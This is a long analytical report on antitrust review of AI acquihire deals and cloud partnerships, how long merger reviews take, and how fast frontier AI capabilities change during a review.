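- Ng and Stuart, using LinkedIn records, found that acquired employees of technology start-ups stayed for 1.75 years and comparable direct hires for 3.1, as Bar-Isaac and colleagues report.
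- Ederer and colleagues found that only 45% of a start-up's staff were still with the buyer after three years, among the 606 start-ups they could match to career records.
- Christopher Stanton of Harvard told an American Bar Association panel that acquired staff are about 25% likelier than direct hires to leave in any year (McKee and Alhorr (2026), in *Acquihires and Labor Markets*).

These figures come from ordinary acquisitions, in which staff get a new employer without choosing one. Kim thinks this lack of choice is why so many leave. In a licence-and-hire deal, each engineer has chosen to move, and those who joined Nvidia from Groq must stay to earn their new shares, so they may well leave more slowly. Even 1.75 years is a long time in frontier AI, and a rival that can hire the team only after that may be too late to compete.

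### Computing power, models and secrets

Cloud partnerships raise a different worry, because a provider such as Amazon sells computing power to developers that compete with the one it has invested in. The provider might refuse them capacity, charge them more or serve them last, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. Foreclosure harms competition only if the other developers cannot easily buy elsewhere, and a provider will do it only if it gains more than it loses in sales.

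Because Amazon owns only part of Anthropic, it has less reason to refuse computing to Anthropic's rivals. If Amazon turned away another developer, it would lose all the profit on that developer's cloud bill, but its 14.6% stake would give it only about 15 cents of each extra dollar that Anthropic earned. It might also sell Anthropic more computing. During a shortage, Amazon can sell the refused capacity to someone else, so favouring Anthropic costs it very little. According to Gear Live, Poolside told its shareholders that data-centre space and contracted computing power now limit AI companies as much as money does. Nobody has shown that Amazon has favoured Anthropic in this way.

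Nvidia has a similar conflict further up the supply chain. It sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic while hiring Poolside's engineers to build models that compete with theirs. Nvidia has a strong reason to keep those customers content, because selling chips is its main business. But the Groq deal may have left them with one fewer alternative supplier if Nvidia treats them badly.

A cloud provider can also limit access to its partner's models. The best-documented case among the partnerships is Microsoft's effect on OpenAI's work with firms on rival clouds, though the CMA did not measure how this affected customers.

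An investor may also see confidential information. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) explain that companies which invest in start-ups learn about new technology, markets and talented engineers while they vet investments and sit on boards. They supplied 29% of American venture money in the late 2000s and 49.8% in the early 2020s. This access becomes a competition problem if the information reaches people who build competing products and the start-up cannot avoid handing it over. Start-ups might then invest less in ideas that a larger company could copy.

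The clearest example is Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and so knows a good deal about what they are working on. After Meta bought 49% of it, Google and OpenAI ended their data contracts because they feared Meta would learn their secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Google had been Scale's largest customer. Both could get the work done elsewhere, so most of the damage probably fell on Scale. A developer that has committed to a cloud provider for ten years can't leave as easily, and FTC staff listed cloud providers' access to developers' sensitive information among their concerns about the partnerships.

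### What became of the start-ups

The companies that buyers left behind have had very different outcomes. Judging a deal's effect means comparing how the company did with how it would have done without the deal, which nobody can observe.

**Inflection** turned to licensing its models to businesses, as the Progressive Policy Institute notes. Its investors had hoped that it might one day be worth over $1 trillion, but the CMA thought that it would probably not have become a serious rival. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an analysis in which early investors got 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times. Those returns would total about $1.8 billion, far more than the $650 million Microsoft paid, so they must include something else, perhaps the shares that investors kept. Either way, investors who settled for a 10% gain on a company they had valued at $4 billion a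 year earlier do not seem to have expected much from it as an independent company.

**Adept** continued under new managers after about two thirds of its staff left for Amazon. Its investors only got back the $414 million they had put in, according to Hutchinson. This too suggests that Adept's prospects were weak.

In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence from **Character.AI** and the company's founders, along with about 30 employees. Much of the money went to buy out investors and staff. Character.AI kept its very popular companion chatbots and most of its people, but it declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, about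 1.2% of what Google had paid, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026). The sale was subject to court approval.

The company's bankruptcy is poor evidence for either side. Losing its founders can't have helped, but the lawsuits concerned the product itself, and the company would probably have faced them under its old leaders too. If it had kept its founders and raised $2.7 billion elsewhere, it might have survived the lawsuits, or it might have run out of money sooner.

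**Windsurf** was on its own for the shortest time. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* describes most of its employees as stranded until Cognition bought the company within days. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but that deal fell through, so Windsurf would probably have joined another AI company even without Google's deal. Its coding assistant is still on the market, and Cognition competes with Google.

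Scale AI had a large business supplying several competing laboratories, and there is little reason to think it would have failed without Meta's investment. Broughman and colleagues report that $12.8 billion of the roughly $14 billion was to go to Scale's shareholders as a dividend. The company says it remains independent, but it can no longer offer the neutrality that its largest customers wanted.

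**Groq** also had a good alternative to its deal with Nvidia. It had raised money shortly before, and OpenAI had been discussing its chips. Now it is raising more to rebuild with about a tenth of its former staff. Groq might have struggled against Nvidia anyway, as most makers of AI chips have, but of all these companies it comes closest to a funded challenger in the buyer's main business.

Poolside is the best example for those who argue that these deals do little harm to competition. It had missed its deadline to pay for a large cluster of chips months before Nvidia made its offer. Without the chips, it could not train models that competed at the frontier, however good its engineers were. If Poolside would otherwise have slowly declined, the deal removed very little competition. Broughman and colleagues accept this argument for older deals, in which large companies hired the staff of start-ups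 that were about to close. They see no harm to competition or innovation if liquidation was the only realistic alternative.

Poolside had not reached that point, though. It failed to raise $2 billion in six weeks, but it might have been able to raise less or sell itself to a smaller developer. American merger law normally excuses a deal with a failing company only if the company has looked for a less harmful buyer. The account of the missed deadline also comes from Poolside's own letter explaining the deal to its shareholders.

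### The case for the deals

Most start-ups never become large independent companies. Of roughly 12,000 start-ups whose investors exited between 2002 and 2020, 61% were sold, 35% failed and 4% listed on a stock market, according to Engine's *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules*. Venture investors accept many failures because they hope to sell the other start-ups at a good price. If authorities made sales to the largest buyers difficult, investors might fund fewer start-ups, and some companies might never be started.

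In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2020) used Census records on high-tech start-ups from 1990 to 2011 and found that an acquisition substantially raised the rate at which their employees founded companies. Large buyers can also bring a struggling company's technology to far more people. Android had fewer than ten employees and was close to shutting down when Google bought it, according to Caminade and colleagues. Nvidia has likewise put Groq's designs into production.

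Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, also argued at the Bar Association's panel that a licence-and-hire deal can leave more competition in place than a takeover, because the start-up may carry on and license its technology to others. She said such deals also free employees from non-compete clauses. On this view, an authority that pushes companies back towards ordinary takeovers would do customers a disservice.

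The concern that merger review discourages investment in start-ups is serious, but the number of deals at stake is small. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* cites research finding that the American agencies challenged 14 start-up acquisitions between 2020 and 2023, up from five between 2011 and 2019. Investors may react to the risk of a challenge as well as to actual ones, but nobody has measured how many AI start-ups would go unfunded if the agencies reviewed a few more deals each year. Several people who predict a drop in investment work for buyers or advise them.

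A licence-and-hire deal is also a worse exit than an ordinary sale for many investors and employees. In a sale, every shareholder of the same class gets the same price per share. Hutchinson argues that licence-and-hire deals tend to concentrate the gains among the founders and engineers whom the buyer hires, and that the licence fee partly serves to stop investors from suing. Later investors do worst because they paid the highest price. People who fear being left behind may be less willing to join a start-up. Groq avoided most of these problems, and Stanton expects employment contracts to adapt, so the harm may shrink.

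The non-exclusive licence is the weakest part of the defence. Hutchinson says the benefit of the technology is "greatly diminished" without the founding engineers, and most of Groq's founding engineers now work for Nvidia. Buyers also don't always use the technology. Hutchinson quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's AI staff did not know what the company would do with Character.AI's technology.

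### Which deals give most reason to worry

Among the licence-and-hire deals, Nvidia's deal with Groq is the most likely to have harmed competition. Groq had money, a distinct technology and a possible customer in OpenAI, and Nvidia dominates the market Groq was trying to enter. But customers got a new product quickly, and Groq's chances on its own were uncertain. A fair judgement would need evidence of how seriously Nvidia took Groq as a competitor. The case against the Inflection and Adept deals is much weaker, because both start-ups seem to have been running out of good options. Poolside was in a similar position as a model developer, but where its engineers went matters more, because Nvidia made offers to so many of them at once and smaller laboratories might have hired some.

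The competition problem in the Scale AI deal comes mainly from the 49% stake, though hiring the chief executive added to it. Customers left Scale because one of their competitors had bought into it. No one can show an observed effect like this for most of these deals, but customers who can switch so quickly are also fairly safe from foreclosure.

The cloud partnerships have probably increased the number of frontier developers so far. In a 2024 interview quoted by Broughman and colleagues, Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei said that anyone who builds such models must be a large company, work with one or get money from a government. Without Microsoft and Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic would have found it much harder to keep up with Google. The partnerships could still harm competition later, if the providers use contracts from this period to steer the developers or to disadvantage others. The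 evidence for this is mostly contract terms and Microsoft's past restrictions on OpenAI. No study has estimated an effect on prices, quality or the entry of new developers.

Benkert and colleagues also model partial investments, and find that a stake that lets the investor block a rival's purchase does less damage than a full acquisition, but that firms buy such stakes more often. Amazon's right to hear first about a change of control at Anthropic is much weaker than a right to block one. Since the founders hold a majority of the votes, a rival could hardly buy Anthropic without their consent anyway.

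## How long do reviews take?

Microsoft announced its deal with Inflection on 19 March 2024, and the CMA cleared it 169 days later. Only the last 50 days counted as a formal review. The CMA spent 15 months on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but the formal review lasted one day.

The total delay in such cases can have four parts. An authority must find out about the deal, gather enough information to open a review, and reach a decision. If it objects, the dispute may go to court. Statutory deadlines mostly cover only the time from the formal opening to the decision.

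### Finding out about a deal

An authority has to find unreported deals itself. This was quick in the best-known AI cases because the companies announced the deals or newspapers covered them widely. The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft and Inflection on 24 April 2024, 36 days after Microsoft's announcement (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). It asked for comments on Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023, 17 days after OpenAI agreed to take Sam Altman back (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

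The terms of a deal can take much longer to become public. For example, the CMA relied on an unpublished side letter between Google and Anthropic.

Speaking to MLex about licence-and-hire deals in June 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said his agency had "gotten better about finding out about them early". Staff who hear of a deal before it closes can ask for information and judge whether it resembles a merger. Ferguson gave no examples, so outsiders cannot tell how early the FTC learns of these deals. Advance warning also helps the FTC less than a filing would, because companies that have not filed don't have to wait while it reads their answers. If they went ahead, the FTC would have to ask a court to stop them, perhaps with evidence gathered in only a few weeks.

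Ferguson also tried to persuade companies that they don't need to avoid filing. He promised a "fair shake" and said he would not hold up a lawful deal. How persuasive that is depends on how long a company that files can expect to wait.

### Before the formal opening

The CMA formally launched its Inflection review on 16 July 2024, 83 days after calling for comments. The same interval was 452 days for OpenAI. The CMA launched the OpenAI review on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision on 5 March, so it had evidently finished the work before the launch. The OpenAI case was the CMA's slowest in AI, even though its formal review was the shortest.

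No statute limits this preparatory period, and authorities prefer to have the documents in hand before the formal review starts, because they must then decide within a fixed time. After the OpenAI decision, the CMA's Joel Bamford acknowledged that the authority was "not blind to the length of time" it had taken, according to Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*. He pointed out that the CMA had finished its other reviews of AI partnerships quickly and had just launched reforms to speed up its merger work.

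Much of the delay in ordinary European cases also comes before the formal review starts. The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) describes two mergers that the European Commission cleared in the second quarter of 2026 after the companies agreed to sell parts of their businesses. In both, the companies signed in October 2025 and notified the Commission in April 2026. The Commission then took the standard 35 working days, about seven weeks. Announcement to decision took around 7.8 months, which was faster than the 2025 average of 11.9 months for similar cases.

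Some inquiries never formally open. The FTC's study of the cloud partnerships took about a year and could not have ended in a decision on any of the deals.

### Deadlines once a review opens

| Authority | What starts the clock | First phase | In-depth review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC or Justice Department | HSR filing | 30 days | Ends 30 days after both companies have substantially complied with a Second Request |
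| CMA | The CMA confirms that it has enough information | 40 working days | 24 weeks, or up to 32 with an extension |
| European Commission | Complete notification | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies | 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions |

The CMA and the Commission can pause the review deadline if companies fail to supply requested information. Without pauses, the two phases together last at most about 40 weeks in Britain and 32 in the EU.

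The American system has no such maximum. If the FTC or the Justice Department still has concerns after 30 days, it issues a Second Request, a demand for further documents and data. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *DOJ revives expedited merger review process* (2026), companies typically need several months and millions of dollars to comply, and no statute sets a deadline for doing so. If they haven't complied within 18 months of filing, the filing expires and they have to start again.

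Companies can in theory shorten the wait by complying quickly, but they often sign a timing agreement in exchange for narrower demands from the agency. In it, they promise not to close the deal for a period after they comply, often 60 to 90 days. The agencies therefore often get more than the 30 days the HSR Act gives them.

### How long American investigations last

The law firm Akin measures Second Request investigations from roughly the time the companies sign or announce a deal until the agency decides whether to challenge it. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) finds that investigations with a published outcome averaged 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 months for most of 2025 and a peak of 13.1 in the third quarter. Those that ended without any agency statement averaged 8.2 months, and the average across both groups was 9.1 months. Justice Department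 investigations averaged 8.0 months, compared with 10.4 at the FTC.

These averages rest on few cases. Akin's breakdown of outcomes for the half-year covers 16 investigations, of which seven ended in settlements, six closed without a statement, one closed with a statement and two ended when the companies abandoned the deal. The agencies keep Second Requests confidential, so Akin relies on their press releases and on what the companies disclose in securities filings, court papers and announcements. It probably misses some investigations that ended without public notice, and if these were shorter, the true average is lower. The agencies issued 41 Second Requests in the 2025 fiscal year but have published outcomes for only 14.

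Dechert, which tracks what it calls significant investigations, also reports an average of 9.9 months for the first half of 2026, based on nine investigations with a median of 10.8 months. The two firms must be counting many of the same cases, so their matching averages don't independently confirm each other.

The drop in review times may not last. In 2018, the Justice Department promised to speed up merger reviews, but average durations kept rising. Akin credits the Trump administration's efforts to streamline reviews, but notes that many of the long investigations that ended in 2025 had begun under President Biden. Settlements, which the previous administration disfavoured, have become the most common outcome. An agency that is ready to settle can finish sooner than one preparing for trial, so part of the drop may come from the agencies' greater willingness to settle rather than from greater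 efficiency.

Nine months is still a long time for companies deciding between a purchase and a licence. Nvidia closed its deal with Groq in about one month.

### Going to court

Neither firm's average includes litigation. Dechert advises companies to allow another 6 to 12 months if they want to fight an American agency's objection, for a total of 16 to 22 months. In one current case, the FTC sued in December 2025 over Henkel's purchase of the adhesives brand Liquid Nails, and the trial began seven months later, on 13 July 2026.

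Regulators can sue soon after the companies hand over their documents. Robinson reports that the FTC and several states sued on 2 December 2026 to block Cintas from buying UniFirst for $5.5 billion, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their Second Requests.

Federal clearance doesn't necessarily end the process either. The Justice Department closed its investigation of Paramount Skydance's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery after eight months and published its reasons. A coalition of state attorneys general then sued to block the merger.

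European courts can take much longer. In the Illumina–Grail case, more than three years passed between the Commission's decision to review the deal and the judgment that it had no power to do so. No authority has yet taken a licence-and-hire deal or a cloud partnership in frontier AI to court. The first such case would probably be slow, because the judge would have to decide whether merger law covers the deal before considering its effect on competition.

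### The AI cases so far

| Deal and authority | Starting point | First known step | Formal opening | Result | Time from starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI, CMA | Altman's return, 21 November 2023 | 8 December 2023 | 4 March 2025 | Did not qualify for review, 5 March 2025 | 15½ months |
| Microsoft–Inflection, CMA | 19 March 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 16 July 2024 | Cleared, 4 September 2024 | 5½ months |
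| Microsoft–Inflection, European Commission | 19 March 2024 | Invited referrals in July 2024 | None | Closed without a decision, 18 September 2024 | 6 months |
| Microsoft–Inflection, Bundeskartellamt | 19 March 2024 | After the Commission closed its case | None reported | Dropped, 29 November 2024 | Over 8 months |
| Nvidia–Groq, Justice Department | 24 December 2025 | Shortly after the announcement | No HSR filing reported | No reported outcome by early December 2026 | Over 11 months so far |
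| Nvidia–Hugging Face, Justice Department | 3 September 2026 | Reported on 28 October 2026 | No Second Request reported by 29 October | Pending | 3 months so far |

Three authorities examined the Inflection deal, and the last finished more than eight months after Microsoft announced it was hiring the team. Even the quickest, the CMA, took longer than the four months it normally has to act on an unreported deal.

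According to Reuters, the Groq inquiry had run for more than eight months when the New York Times disclosed it in September 2026. That was longer than the Justice Department's average Second Request, and the inquiry has now passed 11 months. *规避反垄断审查？*, by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the people who described the inquiry to the newspaper stressed that the department had reached no conclusion and might find that Nvidia did nothing wrong. The companies made no filing that could start a waiting period, so the department has no deadline and Nvidia has not had to wait.

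Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is going through the ordinary merger review process. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, with more than three million models and over 18 million users. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, of which $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion would be in shares to retain staff. The deal cannot close until regulators clear it.

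The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department is also conducting a wider investigation, begun under Biden, into how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other companies. By 29 October, it had neither announced a Second Request nor moved to challenge the deal, according to the Taiwanese report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and to support rival hardware and clouds. If the promise is sincere, it could become the basis of a settlement, though someone would have to check that Nvidia kept it.

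Nvidia expects to close the Hugging Face deal in the first half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that this target had not changed. That leaves time for an in-depth Justice Department investigation of average length, which would end in early May, eight months after the announcement. One as long as the FTC's average would run into July and miss the target, and a lawsuit could delay the closing into 2028.

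The main difference between the two Nvidia cases is how delay affects Nvidia. While the department studies Hugging Face, the two companies remain separate, and Nvidia risks staff leaving and the business losing value. While the department studies Groq, Nvidia already has the engineers and the technology. A slow inquiry brings legal fees and some uncertainty, but it also gives Nvidia more time to integrate the team into its own business. Nvidia therefore has much more reason to answer questions quickly about Hugging Face than about Groq.

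Nvidia presumably accepted the slower route because Hugging Face is valuable mostly for the developers who use its platform, and Nvidia would not have gained them by licensing software and hiring engineers. This is one reason to doubt that large companies can avoid review whenever they like. Avoiding review works best when the assets they want are people and know-how.

### What slows reviews down

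A deal that keeps changing is hard to review. The CMA called Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI complex and said it had kept evolving during the investigation. The authority had to judge the partnership in its current form, so evidence about an exclusive computing contract became much less useful when Microsoft gave up most of that exclusivity in January 2025, 13 months after the call for comments. A takeover agreement may also change during a review, but the plan for one company to own the other usually doesn't. Cloud partnerships depend on contract terms that the companies can rewrite at any time if both agree.

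This delay had some benefits. OpenAI ended up freer to buy computing elsewhere, and an authority that had ruled on the old terms in early 2024 might have needed to open a new inquiry within a year. But an authority that waits for a partnership to settle may wait a long time, since Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their terms again since the CMA's decision.

Agencies also have limited staff for in-depth work. The FTC and the Justice Department issued 66 Second Requests in fiscal 2021 and 37 in 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*, and 59 in 2024. They issued 41 in 2025, or 2.1% of reported deals, a share that ComplexDiscovery's *The second request pulse* (2026) puts within the narrow range of the past decade. Preliminary counts of reported deals rose about 22%, from 2,101 in fiscal 2025 to 2,555 in fiscal 2026.

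Both agencies have also lost experienced people. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said, some months before he left, that applicants no longer needed the substantial profile the division used to require. He presented this as good news for young lawyers, but it may not help an inquiry like Groq's, which raises legal questions that few people have handled.

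Staff shortages probably delay reviews of licence-and-hire deals more than other reviews. A notified merger has a 30-day deadline, and if the agency misses it, the companies may close the deal. An unreported deal has no such deadline, so a manager with too few lawyers has a good reason to assign them to the notified merger first. Neither agency has published figures on how it divides its staff between the two kinds of case.

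### The Justice Department's faster track

On 23 July 2026 the Justice Department announced a return to "targeted" Second Requests, which it had used in the past. Companies can choose to send it a limited set of documents and data first, on the issues most likely to decide the case. The steps after that, as Davis Polk sets them out, have dates attached:

1. The companies certify that they have produced the priority material.
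2. The division's leaders meet them within 21 days.
3. Within another 14 days, the department says whether it will close the investigation, narrow it or carry on as before.

A company with a good case could therefore get an answer about five weeks after it hands over the priority material. If the department continues its review, the companies give up some of their statutory timing rights. They cannot certify full compliance until 30 days after they finish producing documents and 45 days after they produce certain databases, and they must then wait another 60 days before closing. This puts at least 90 days between the last document and the closing, compared with the 30 the statute requires.

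Davis Polk expects many companies to work on full compliance at the same time in case the fast track fails, which would reduce the savings. The fast track covers only Justice Department cases, though the FTC has taken a similar "quick look" at some deals without announcing a formal track. Akin's figures for the first half of 2026 cover investigations that ended before the July announcement, so they can't show whether the fast track works.

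Nvidia could benefit from the fast track if the department issues a Second Request for Hugging Face. But the bargain depends on the department's power to delay a closing, and the Groq deal had already closed.

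## How much does frontier AI change during a review?

Since the Justice Department began looking into Nvidia's deal with Groq, Anthropic has released three versions of its Claude Fable model, in June, September and November 2026. While the CMA was reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, from late 2023 to March 2025, AI developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. An authority that takes ten months to review a deal will probably be deciding about different products from the ones it started with, though how different depends on what one measures.

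### How fast the models improve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

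In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It updated the figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

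The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Most of the times in the new set are also estimates.

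Equal multiples of time horizon don't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less for today's leading models, which are well past the unusual range of 2 to 30 minutes.

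A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are mostly software, machine-learning and security problems with answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design tests for its own research, staff judged none of the tests good enough to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on the work their employees give to models. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. The slower growth matters more for estimating change during a review, which depends on the growth rate and not the level, but this finding rests on a few months of data from one company.

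### Rankings, chips and open models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It left the index unchanged during the summer's big launches to keep scores comparable. But the frontier was moving so quickly that on 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index, dropping a science test that the best models had saturated. It replaced the index again on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the new version with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

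A one-point lead means little. On the research group Epoch AI's own index, GPT-6 Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5, so the two rankings disagreed about which model was ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch's index after its release on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 3 December it also led Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale built for comparisons over time. An index shows which model does best on a chosen set of tests, but not how many customers would switch for a few extra points.

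Computing power grows more slowly than task length. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months, according to Epoch's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Other ways of counting give faster growth:

- All the AI computing power installed so far has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and doubles every seven months (Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).
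- The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, because newer chips are better at that work than their raw speed suggests (Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

All three are worldwide totals, so they leave out who gets the chips.

The fourth measure is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the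 same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

The lag also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. This may be partly because 60% of the new index uses private test sets or held-out answers, which developers can't train on.

### What that means over the length of a review

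If something doubles every *D* months, then over a review of *T* months it grows by

growth = 2^(*T*/*D*)

where *T*/*D* is the number of doublings that fit into the review. For chips sold per quarter, *D* is nine months. A ten-month review contains 10/9, or about 1.1, doublings, so quarterly sales of computing power grow about 2.2 times while it runs. With METR's 3.6 months, the same review contains nearly 2.8 doublings.

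| Length of review | Chips sold per quarter (*D* = 9 months) | Length of task that models complete (*D* = 3.6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5½ months (the CMA on Microsoft–Inflection) | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 months (about the average in-depth American investigation) | 2.2 times | 6.9 times |
| 15 months (roughly the CMA on Microsoft–OpenAI) | 3.2 times | 18 times |
| 22 months (a long American case, with litigation) | 5.4 times | 69 times |

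So if the best model can do a week's work when a review opens, it should manage about seven weeks' work ten months later, and around four months' work after 15. The last figure in the table is best read as a sign that the trend can't be trusted that far ahead. The effect of a small error in *D* also grows quickly. If the true doubling time is up to 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, growth over 15 months could be anywhere from about 14 to 25 times.

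*D* has fallen in recent years and may keep changing. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research had probably caused much of this speedup, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

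None of these numbers measures market power, which is a company's ability to raise prices or let quality fall without losing too many customers. If every developer's models improve at the same rate, their market shares may not change. Chip sales can double every nine months whether one company makes most of the chips or five companies share the business.

Falling prices are also weak evidence about market power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. But a monopolist whose costs were falling sharply would probably cut its prices too, though by less than competing firms would. An authority learns more about market power from what customers do, as when Google and OpenAI stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta invested in it.

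### What a moving market does to a court case

Two American cases against large technology companies show how judges deal with a market that changes during litigation. Neither was a merger review, though one challenged two old mergers.

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that the company had bought its rivals to keep a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The FTC's definition of that market left Snapchat as the main competitor and excluded TikTok and YouTube. The trial began in April 2025, and Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

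By then, Americans spent only about 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Meta's apps, as one would expect if the apps are substitutes. Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which made Meta's share too small for a monopoly.

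The timing was decisive because the FTC wanted an order against a continuing violation. It therefore had to show that Meta held a monopoly in 2025, not just in 2015 or 2020. Meta had also helped to change the market during the case by filling its apps with short videos in response to TikTok. That is legitimate competition, but it means a defendant can change the evidence just by running its business for five years. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

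The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both requests on 2 September 2025. One of his main reasons was that AI chatbots had brought well-funded challengers into a market that had seen hardly any for years.

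The same change also led him to widen the order. He barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's Gemini chatbot as well as for search, so that Google couldn't repeat the strategy in the new market, and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. In December 2025 he limited its default contracts to one year, so that competitors get a regular chance to bid.

The department had also changed its mind about AI during the case. In November 2024 it proposed that Google give up its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the idea in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences in a field that was still developing.

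New competition ended the FTC's case against Meta but only changed the remedy against Google, because the court had already found that Google broke the law. An authority challenging an AI deal under Section 7 would be somewhere between these two cases. It would have to prove only that the deal may substantially lessen competition, not that the company has a monopoly. But the company could cite every new model released since the deal as evidence of healthy competition, and it would have more models to cite the longer the case ran.

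### Does catching up cure the problem?

One response is that merger review is too slow for AI, and that authorities end up ruling on markets that no longer exist. The CMA's Inflection case gives this some support, even though it was fairly quick. The CMA's data on chatbot visits ended in April 2024, and newer models had caught up with Inflection's by the time it ruled in September. An authority in this position may object to a lead that has already vanished, or clear a deal because the start-up looks weak at that moment.

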